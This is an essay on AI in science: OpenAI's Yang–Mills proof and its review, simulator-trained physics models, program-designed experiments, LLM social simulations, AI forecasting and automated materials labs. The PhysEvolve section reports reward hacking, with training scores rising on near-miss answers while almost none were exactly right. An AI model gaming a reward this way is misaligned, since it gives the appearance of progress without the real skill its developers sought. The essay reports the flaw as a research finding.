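In October 2026, OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954. *Yang-Mills Exists*, on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains that it turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. The pure theory describes gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, without the quarks that they bind together.

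Gluons are disturbances in a field, which has a value at every point in space and time. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the prize problem, starts from the fact that quantum particles have no definite trajectories. A quantum field has no definite history either, so physicists calculate with a weighted average over all its possible histories. But a field has values at infinitely many points, and it isn't obvious that such an average is well defined. In practice, physicists replace space and time with a grid of points, do the calculation, and repeat it with finer and finer grids.

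Some quantities grow without limit as the grid gets finer. A simple sum shows how physicists can deal with this. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N is about 7.5 when N is a thousand and 14.4 when N is a million, and it never stops growing. But if we subtract the natural logarithm of N, we get 0.578 and 0.577, and the difference approaches a fixed value as N grows. Physicists similarly adjust the strength of the force as they refine the grid, and their predictions appear to settle. To prove that the theory is well defined, they have to show that a version with no grid exists and satisfies a list of axioms. For example, probabilities can't be negative, and the laws have to be the same for observers moving at different steady speeds.

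In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to examine them. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chaired a committee of five. The proof ran to 1,147 pages and had a version in Lean, according to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The committee focused on whether the formal definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

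The first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The proof went online on 10 November, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026).

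The committee accepted only the existence of the pure theory. According to the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, OpenAI's wider claims cover quantum chromodynamics, which includes quarks, and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. On 25 November, the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

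The other half of the prize problem, the *mass gap*, also remains open. *Reality's glue* (Brooks, 2026) describes it as the question of how mass emerges from a theory whose gluons start out massless. A solution would have to prove that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy.

### Why the proof is not evidence about nature

An observation supports a theory if it would have been less likely under a rival theory. The Yang–Mills proof would be equally valid in a universe with different forces, so it isn't evidence about which forces ours has. Mathematical physicists had already shown that several simpler quantum theories are well defined, but those proofs didn't make the theories true. The pure theory has no quarks, so it can't describe a proton. The evidence that Yang–Mills theory describes nature comes from experiments, and Brooks notes that calculations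 on grids already matched their results.

Even a proof that the theory was not well defined might have changed little. In 2021, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin published a proof that a simplified relative of the Higgs field loses all its interactions as the grid becomes infinitely fine. Physicists still use the theory of the Higgs field, treating it as an approximation that fails at very short distances.

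4gravitons points out that physicists might want a rigorous proof in a controversial case where sceptics don't trust the usual approximations, and that they need a precisely defined theory first. So Karch goes a little too far in saying, in remarks reported by 虎嗅网, that the Yang–Mills proof only tidied up a matter for people who are fussy about mathematics and that no physicist cares.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows even more clearly that a theorem about equations may not carry over to the world. It proves that, under the equations, a smoothly flowing fluid can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Smithsonian Magazine notes that no real fluid can do this. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so the equations would stop describing it accurately before its speed became infinite.

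### Has AI made a major discovery in physics?

In February 2026, Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* described a result by three physicists working with OpenAI's models as a "significant discovery". The result concerns amplitudes, the numbers physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. The physicists had worked out gluon amplitudes by hand for up to six particles, but the expressions had become very long. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of particles. Another version of the model then found a proof in about 12 hours, and the formula also passed a check against a standard step-by-step method.

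Chandra and colleagues wrote eight months later that AI agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The two judgments are compatible because the gluon formula, though new and useful to specialists, describes what an existing theory implies, and checking it did not require a particle accelerator.

In early December, 虎嗅网 still knew of no major physics discovery led by AI, although physicists were writing far more papers. High-energy theory submissions to the main preprint server rose by about 30 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, while annual growth had never exceeded 8 per cent in the previous 20 years. Some physicists told Aaronson that their field was 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard expects that by summer 2027 AI will be able to do most of the creative steps and write whole papers by itself.

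Daniel Harlow of MIT doubts that the deepest questions will follow the pattern of mathematics. He said nobody can give physicists a machine-checked certificate for a theory of quantum gravity, because it isn't clear what the rules are. This difficulty could remain even if Schwartz's forecast comes true, since a system might write excellent papers about theories that nobody can test.

### Why quantum gravity is hard to test

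General relativity describes gravity, quantum mechanics describes the other forces, and the two conflict in extreme places such as black holes. Physicists want a theory of quantum gravity that reconciles them. String theory is the leading candidate, but by a common estimate it allows 10^500 different universes, and nobody knows whether ours is among them.

Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies about 10^15 times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful accelerator ever built. With the same magnets, a collider's radius must grow in proportion to its energy. The LHC's radius is about 4.3 kilometres, so a collider that reached those energies would need a radius of more than 400 light years. Karch told Kagan-Kans that physicists have plenty of ideas and that the problem is experiments.

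AI can add to those ideas. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford posted a new proposal for quantum gravity and said that some of its calculations and proofs had come from months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra, 虎嗅网 reports. Rival theories can each be consistent and agree with every measurement so far, so meeting those standards would not be enough to support the claim, made by some people online, that AI had found a unified theory.

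Some proposals make predictions that astronomers can test. One such prediction is that high-energy light travels slightly slower than low-energy light, a difference that would add up over a long journey. In 2009, NASA's Fermi telescope detected a very energetic photon from an explosion about seven billion light years away. The simplest version of the idea predicted a delay of roughly half a second to a second. The photon arrived less than a second after the explosion's first light, early enough to cast serious doubt on that version. An AI system could help by looking for more testable predictions, but astronomers would still have to make the observations.

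### Olympiad problems from a simulator

Physics simulators can also produce practice questions. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with MuJoCo, a simulator popular in robotics. A program assembled random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and slopes, ran the simulator, and turned the recording into a question, such as how fast a certain block is moving after three seconds. The model got a reward if its answer was within 5 per cent of the simulator's.

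The researchers discarded about 15 per cent of the questions because their answers stayed the same when an object was removed or two parts were glued together. A model could have answered those questions correctly even if it misunderstood the scene.

All five trained models improved on a set of 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, by between 4.3 and 7.5 percentage points. The strongest model's score rose from 35.6 to 40.0 per cent, or about three more problems. On questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, one model gained 17.9 points. Many of those questions closely match what the simulator covers.

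Prabhudesai and colleagues call this "sim-to-real transfer", but the "real" tests are exam questions, which often make the same idealisations as a simulator. Suppose weights of 2 kg and 1 kg hang from opposite ends of a string over a pulley. An exam will usually say that the pulley has no mass or friction, so the weights accelerate at 9.8 × (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 3.3 metres per second squared. If the pulley is a solid 1 kg disc, the falling weight also has to set it spinning, which adds half the disc's mass to the bottom of the fraction and reduces the acceleration to 9.8/3.5 = 2.8. A student who answers 3.3 would get full marks but be wrong about that pulley.

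A simulator can include the pulley's mass, but only a measurement can show whether the simulator has left out anything else that matters. No test in the study involved measuring a real object. The trained models also improved on mathematics tests, so they probably learned, in part, to carry out long chains of reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence that the training improves exam performance, but only weak evidence that it improves predictions about real objects.

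*PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing against the world by using real videos. It adapted the self-play of Absolute Zero, replacing the Python interpreter with a physics simulator. One model wrote scenes and then answered questions about videos of them.

A direct adaptation failed, partly because it gave credit for answers that were close but wrong. The reward for writing a puzzle was 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, where a is the average score of the attempts to solve it. If every attempt was wrong but earned half marks, a was 0.5 and the puzzle got the maximum reward. Training scores rose while hardly any answers were exactly right. Hu and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions with no partial credit. They also ran scenes with and without a given object, so that they could use the simulator to answer questions about what would have happened without that object.

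After training, the model gained 7.4 and 24.4 points on two sets of questions about simulated scenes, including scenes with cloth and fluids, which it had never trained on. On two sets of questions about real videos, it gained only 2.5 and 2.3 points. The tests also differ in other ways, so the simulator may not account for the whole gap, but it seems that some of the skill carried over to the real world and much of it did not.

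### An experiment designed by a program

When Mario Krenn was a student in Vienna, nobody in his group could find an arrangement of equipment that would produce the effect they wanted in a quantum experiment. Krenn solved the problem by describing the available components mathematically, writing a program to search for useful combinations, and leaving it running overnight. By morning, the program had produced a file with a proposed solution. The University of Vienna recounts this in *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, a September 2026 article about a *Nature* paper on such methods.

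Such a program has to calculate, for example, what happens at a beam splitter, a mirror that lets half the light through. Quantum theory gives each possible outcome an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude's size gives the outcome's probability. For a single photon, the amplitude is 1/√2 for passing through and i/√2 for reflecting, where i² = −1. Suppose two identical photons arrive at the same moment from opposite sides. They can leave in different directions if both pass through, with amplitude 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2, or if both reflect, with amplitude i/√2 × i/√2 = −1/2. These amplitudes sum to zero, so the photons always leave in the same direction.

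A search program applies rules like these to a whole chain of components and checks whether the light ends up in the desired state. The program computed both the arrangement and the state it should produce, but people then had to build the apparatus from real lasers, crystals and detectors. In 2018, the Vienna group reported an experiment based on one of the program's designs. It entangled three photons, using three possible states for each instead of the usual two. The group's measurements confirmed the entanglement, which means that the photons gave correlated results that separate descriptions of each photon cannot explain.

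The design was a discovery about what quantum theory allows, and the measurements showed that it worked with real equipment. The experiment didn't reveal a new law, and if it had failed, the group would first have suspected a fault in the equipment, such as a misaligned mirror. Instruments designed by programs could still help people find new laws. The University of Vienna reports that in several areas of physics, AI can propose experiments that give more precise results than experiments designed by people, and a more precise experiment can expose smaller errors in a theory.

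### Nearly exact, within known limits

Krenn's program could produce a working design because physicists had tested quantum optics thoroughly. If a theory has passed very precise tests, a simulator that solves its equations accurately can be nearly exact within known limits. nLab's *quantization of Yang-Mills theory* quotes Jaffe and Witten calling quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electric charge, "extremely accurate". The theory's prediction for the strength of the electron's magnetism agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion.

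Lens designers know the limits of a simulation they often use. It treats light as straight rays, so a perfect lens focuses a star to a single point. Light is a wave, so the lens actually produces a small disc, whose diameter is 2.44 times the wavelength times the lens's f-number. For green light, the disc is about 2.7 micrometres wide at f/2 and 21 micrometres at f/16. If a camera's pixels are 4 micrometres wide, the simulation is accurate enough at f/2 but not at f/16. Designers can calculate when to stop trusting it because they have a better theory to compare it with.

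For design, this seems a good reply to the worry that a physics simulator is only a model. An AI system that searches for lenses in such a simulator should find designs that work, as long as manufacturers can make the parts accurately and the search stays within the limits.

The reply is less convincing when the aim is to find new laws. In 1859, Newton's theory also seemed nearly exact, and nobody had a better theory to show where it would fail. Mercury travels about 540 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, so the unexplained 43 arcseconds were less than one part in ten million. Most engineers could ignore such a small error. It became evidence against Newton's law only because astronomers had recorded Mercury's position for many years.

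## Society, with simulated economies and simulated people

People often respond to predictions, unlike Mercury, which kept to its orbit whatever astronomers predicted. If a navigation app shows enough drivers that a back road is clear, they will fill it. If newspapers report that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

Social simulators also have no agreed equations for what a voter or a shopkeeper will do next, whereas materials scientists can write down the equation for a crystal's electrons even when they can't solve it. In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) trace the hope of finding universal laws of social life to the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte, and observe that each new wave of computational methods revives it.

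Experiments are scarce too. Researchers can give cash grants to a few thousand randomly chosen people and compare them with others, but they can't rerun the 2008 financial crisis with a different interest rate.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that it is naive to predict the effects of a new policy from relationships in past data, because those relationships partly reflect how people responded to the old policy and may change under a new one.

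Suppose that in an imaginary country, the unemployment rate in per cent is

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. For decades the central bank has aimed for 2 per cent inflation. Actual inflation has varied between 1 and 3 per cent, but people have always expected 2. An economist who compares inflation with unemployment will therefore find that

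unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

This formula fits the past perfectly, and it implies that 6 per cent inflation would cut unemployment to 3 per cent. The government tries it, and unemployment falls to 3 per cent at first. Then people come to expect 6 per cent inflation, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent while prices keep rising three times as fast as before. More data from the old period would not have prevented the mistake, because expected inflation never changed during that period.

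A simulator could include people's expectations, but its builders would need to know how people revise them, and the old data contain no evidence about that.

### Workers and a tax planner that learn together

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, tried to build people's responses to policy into the simulator. Their simulated workers move around a grid, gather or trade wood and stone, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more per house. Each run covers ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulator shares out the revenue equally.

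The workers and the planner all learn by reinforcement learning. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in an expanded version of the study, give a worker's utility as

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins, L is the labour done so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value as the worker gets richer. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by productivity. Training is unstable if the workers and the planner all start learning at once, because each tax change alters what the workers should do. The researchers therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

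They compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from their *elasticity*, which measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy of 100 workers who don't affect one another, the formula is optimal, and the planner learned almost the same taxes. In the economy with trade, the 2020 planner scored 16 per cent higher than the formula on equality multiplied by productivity. The 2021 planner scored 12 per cent higher with four workers and 8.6 per cent higher with ten.

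The formula did worse in the second economy because it assumes that one worker's choices don't affect another's income. When the planner raised the tax rate on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. The poorest workers, who sold those materials, then earned less, even though the higher rate didn't apply to them. Workers also learned to alternate between high-income and low-income years, which reduced their total tax.

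This is a useful discovery about economic theory. It shows that a formula derived for one kind of economy can give poor results in another, and nobody has to measure a real economy to confirm it. An economist could look in tax records for the same effect of trade.

Zheng and colleagues went further in 2021 and wrote that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the workers adapt to each policy. That seems only partly right. The planner can't make the imaginary government's mistake of assuming that behaviour will stay the same, but how the workers adapt depends on a utility function and a list of actions that the researchers chose.

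For example, suppose η is 0.5, a worker has 100 coins, and a house sells for 20. Ignoring redistribution, building the house adds about 1.91 to the worker's utility from coins without tax and 0.98 with a 50 per cent tax. The tax stops the worker from building if we assume the labour reduces utility by 1.2, but not if we assume it reduces utility by 0.9. The simulator calculates the response correctly either way, but only evidence about real workers could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

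*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax systems also depends on the measure of welfare and on the simulator leaving out some of the ways people respond to taxes. Real taxpayers can emigrate, retire early, hide income or vote out the government. Even within the simulator, the best taxes changed when the researchers changed which workers started near the wood and stone. Because training compares billions of policies, it may favour those that benefit most from mistaken assumptions, much as a search for materials favours large errors.

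In one experiment in the 2020 study, people controlled the workers in a simplified version of the game for real money. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't design a usable interface for it, and divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people produced less than the AI workers. The learned tax did about as well as Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and significantly better on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. The experiment didn't directly test the 16 per cent gain, because it used a fixed set of tax rates, while the planner behind that gain could change its rates every year.

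People also blocked one another's access to materials and trapped one another in corners, which the AI workers had not done. Zheng and colleagues did not endorse using their tax rates in a real economy, and a later paper from the project, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls its simulation a proof of concept.

### People simulated from interviews

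A language model is trained on a great deal of what people have written about their lives, so it may be able to imitate them without a utility function. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town whose residents were language models with memories and plans. The researchers asked the residents questions, such as how they would react if their breakfast was burning, and 100 people judged how believable the answers were.

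A simulated person's answer can be believable but still wrong about the particular person being simulated. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated people with the real ones. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model then read each person's interview transcript and predicted their survey answers.

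The original version of the study reported an accuracy of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the model got right. Simulations that used only facts such as age, sex and race reached about 70 per cent.

Park and colleagues have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives their new results, and the last column divides each figure by 79.5.

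| Source of the answers | Matching answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
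| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A program that always gives the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the adjusted measure, so 87 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the interviews closed half of the gap between that program and people's own consistency. The transcripts directly answered only about one question in ten, so the model did more than look up answers. For about four in ten, the transcripts gave some basis for an inference. For example, someone who says they are a full-time student probably doesn't have a boss.

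The interviews did not help predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, the simulations were no more accurate than guessing the average choice for everyone. The simulated people chose the most profitable option too often. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in another game. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one below the other player's. Language models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

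### When simulated people are too consistent

A simulation can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the population. Even when the simulation used interviews and surveys, the simulated answers had only 87 per cent of the spread of real ones. They also correlated too strongly with political ideology, at 0.38 on average instead of 0.26. A researcher who surveyed only the simulated people would overestimate how closely Americans' opinions follow their politics.

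Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments on both the real and the simulated participants. The simulations ranked the experiments well by effect size, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold.

This matters to anyone who uses a simulation to plan an experiment. Suppose a treatment really shifts the average answer by 0.2 standard deviations. A researcher needs about 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift. If a simulation suggests a shift of 0.98, the researcher will think 17 per group are enough, and the experiment will have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding the effect.

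Other studies report better results. Anthis and colleagues cite a test by Hewitt and others in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average effects across 70 experiments with representative American samples, after an adjustment for measurement error. This is strong evidence that language models can tell large effects from small ones. They could still exaggerate the size of the effects, because multiplying every prediction by five would leave the correlation unchanged.

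*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how different groups answer surveys and is small enough to run on a laptop. On questions it hadn't seen, from families of surveys it had trained on, about 4.5 per cent of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. That is a small improvement on a statistical model based on demographics (5.1 per cent) and on assuming that every group answers like the country as a whole (5.6 per cent). In a separate test on new questions, which are closer to what a researcher hoping for a discovery would ask, the model did worse than two general-purpose Claude models.

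### Validating a simulated society

Researchers already use simulated people to study policies. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) asks simulated adults with different skills to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, and cites a simulation of universal basic income with more than 10,000 agents. In many of these studies the agents interact, so errors in individual agents can build up.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example of how a small change in one person can alter what a crowd does. There are 100 people in a square. One will start a riot alone, one will join once somebody else is rioting, one will join once two others are, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the first person riots alone. A simulator could therefore model 99 people perfectly, be slightly wrong about the hundredth, and predict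 one rioter instead of 100.

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour looked realistic. Most studies ran their simulation only once, although the same model can give different results each time.

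Even objective checks often tested the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg argue that matching the style of real posts does little to support a simulation meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network. They say researchers should check whether the agents share posts and form connections as people do. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of the review, mentions a simulation of Reddit in which an initial like or dislike influenced the agents more than it influences people.

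Language models are also trained on the social science literature. If simulated users sort themselves into like-minded groups, the model may be repeating a published finding, so agreement with known patterns is weak evidence that it would correctly predict unknown ones.

One main kind of social model is simple enough to understand easily, and the other is complicated but closely fitted to data. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, an example of the first kind, was unrealistic, but anyone could see how mild preferences about neighbours produced divided neighbourhoods. Larooij and Törnberg think simulated societies of language models risk having neither advantage, because they are usually too complicated to explain and too poorly tested to trust.

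Anthis and colleagues reply that the problems are tractable. They suggest giving models richer information about individuals, training them on social science data, and testing them repeatedly as they improve. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false ones. Larooij and Törnberg come fairly close to this view, since they also see a role for simulations early in developing a theory.

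The results from Park and colleagues support the reply for surveys, because richer information reduced seven of the eight distortions they measured. But their participants answered alone, so the study doesn't validate a simulation in which people influence one another. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to that case, testing whether a model can predict how a particular user will respond to a post. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports that models simulating who falls for misinformation give too much weight to attitudes and too little to social networks.

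A new policy is even harder to simulate, because the models were trained on text that people wrote under old policies. That text may include how people reacted to similar changes elsewhere, which the economist in the inflation example didn't know. But if nobody has tried anything similar, the Lucas critique applies to the models too.

### Forecasts that events can check

AI systems have made clearer progress at predicting real events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, AI bots and people give probabilities for questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus' *FutureEval* programme scores the forecasts once the answers are known. A bot is typically a language model that searches for relevant news and past cases, reasons about them and states a probability, without needing to simulate a society.

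Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a perfect record means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so forecasters should be compared on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

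Metaculus bases these scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If the professionals give 60 per cent to an event that occurs and the bots give 49 per cent, the professionals lead by 100 × ln(0.60/0.49), or about 20 points. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to forecasts of 60 per cent and 59.8 per cent.

The summer result was a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could be better by around six. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. However, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the separate summer Metaculus Cup, a bot was leading on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

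Other evidence is more disputed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar tie on the institute's own benchmark, against people with outstanding forecasting records. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse. An AI system can therefore do well on those questions by copying the market price. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that systems tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does.

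The Metaculus results nevertheless show real skill, and they didn't require an accurate social simulator. Forecasts are verified against actual events, so a forecaster can't change its scores by making its predictions more believable.

But predicting events is easier than predicting the effects of a new policy. In the imaginary country, a forecaster who used the formula "6 − 0.5 × inflation" would have had an excellent record for decades and then been badly wrong about the policy of 6 per cent inflation. A good record under existing policies is evidence about what will happen if those policies continue.

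### Three ways to study one tax

Suppose a government is thinking of raising its top rate of income tax. A simulated economy might reveal a side effect that nobody had considered, such as lower earnings for people who sell to the rich. Economists could then look for it in countries that have raised similar taxes. The simulation couldn't show how large the effect would be, because that depends on how real people value money and leisure.

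A population of language models could help the government find confusing questions in a planned survey, estimate roughly which groups would support the tax, and suggest reasons for opposing it that officials had missed. But saying what one thinks of a tax is different from deciding whether to work less because of it, and the simulated participants predicted survey answers much better than they predicted choices about money.

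Forecasters could estimate the chance that parliament will pass the tax and how much revenue it would raise. If parliament rejects the tax, nobody can score the revenue forecast. If parliament passes it, the government will learn how much revenue the tax raised, but not how much the old rate would have raised. To estimate that, economists need a comparison, such as similar people in a neighbouring region where the rate stayed the same.

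## Automated laboratories, which train on real experiments

A chemist can make two samples that differ in one ingredient and measure both, whereas an economist can't rerun a year with a different tax rate. Some researchers therefore want to drop the simulator and use experimental results as the score. A *closed-loop laboratory* is an automated laboratory in which an AI system chooses experiments and learns from the measured results.

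The system proposes an experiment, such as heating two powders together at a certain temperature. Robots make the sample, an instrument measures it, and the system uses the result to decide what to try next. It can train a neural network on the results, as AlphaZero trained on its games, or store them to use in later proposals, as AlphaEvolve does. In both cases the results are measurements of a real material, so they can't contain a simulator's model error.

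### Periodic Labs and a physical reward

Periodic Labs, a start-up in Menlo Park, California, has built its business on this idea. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the GNoME paper. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* quotes the company as saying that "nature is our RL [reinforcement learning] environment" and that "the ground truth is the experiment".

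Fedus's argument starts from how ChatGPT learned. People compared pairs of answers, a network learned to predict which one they would prefer, and its predictions became the reward. In a podcast interview summarised in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), he said this kind of reward isn't sensitive to whether an answer is correct. Mathematicians can use a proof checker instead, but a proof checker can't determine whether an alloy will crack when heated.

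Periodic's launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), gives two more reasons for building laboratories. A single experiment can produce gigabytes of data that exist nowhere else, and a laboratory can record its failures, which researchers seldom publish. A model trained only on accounts of recipes that worked has little evidence about which recipes fail.

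Cubuk also argued that a chatbot "can't just reason for days" and make an incredible discovery, because people can't either and have to run many trials first (The American Bazaar, 2025). This has turned out to be wrong for mathematics but still seems right for materials.

In mid-September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Neon, which has about a trillion parameters. The company, which wants to discover superconductors, trained Neon on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray measurements of materials. Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic had built. Interpreting experiments is harder than it sounds. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was too optimistic when it wrote in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that when you predict a material's properties and then make it, "you know definitively whether you were right", as an earlier automated laboratory shows.

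### A-Lab's 17 days

A-Lab makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Gerbrand Ceder, one of its leaders, had said in 2017 that an AlphaGo Zero-style search for superconductors would need a machine like this. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab's first long run.

The team chose targets that density functional theory (DFT) predicted would be stable or very nearly stable. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes by analogy with similar materials, and another model chose the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and put it in an X-ray instrument. Software then estimated what the sample contained. If the target made up half of the sample or less, a planning algorithm suggested another recipe.

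That algorithm assumed that powders react two at a time, and it avoided routes that use up most of the available energy before the final step. The first route to one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, passed through two compounds so stable that only 0.008 eV per atom was left to drive the last reaction. The algorithm found a route through a different compound that left 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. These energies came from DFT calculations, so A-Lab still used simulations to choose its experiments, though it scored them with measurements.

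A-Lab tested 353 recipes, or about 21 a day, and 30 per cent of them produced their target. The team originally reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. It has since corrected this to 36 out of 57 and no longer claims that the compounds were new to science. Recipes based on published work produced 30 of the 36, and recipes from the planning algorithm produced the other six.

Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but according to DFT it is unstable by 0.12 eV per atom, a large error by the standards of these searches. With a more realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer count as stable. An agent that searched only with DFT could have kept proposing it indefinitely.

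### What an X-ray pattern leaves open

Atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers, which reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. If the layers repeat at a distance d and the X-rays have wavelength λ, there can be a peak where

λ = 2d sin θ

and the instrument records it at an angle of 2θ from the original beam. The positions and heights of the peaks make up a pattern that researchers compare with the patterns of possible structures. In *Rietveld refinement*, software adjusts the details of a proposed structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible.

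One of A-Lab's targets was Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted crystal, layers that contain nickel alternate with layers that don't, so the arrangement repeats every 4.2 ångströms. With X-rays of the usual wavelength, 1.54 ångströms, this gives a peak at about 21 degrees. If the nickel and magnesium atoms are mixed at random, all the layers are alike, so the arrangement repeats every 2.1 ångströms and its first peak is at 43 degrees, with none at 21.

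The team had made this sample by regrinding and reheating an earlier product by hand, and counted it as a success. But Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the pattern had no peak at 21 degrees. They concluded that the sample was a random mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, a kind of material that chemists had studied for years.

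In other cases the X-rays couldn't settle the matter. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 electrons while an antimony atom has 51, so swapping them hardly changes the pattern. A-Lab reported an oxide of lead, tin and antimony in which the tin and antimony atoms occupied separate positions, but its calculated pattern is almost identical to that of a known compound in which they are mixed.

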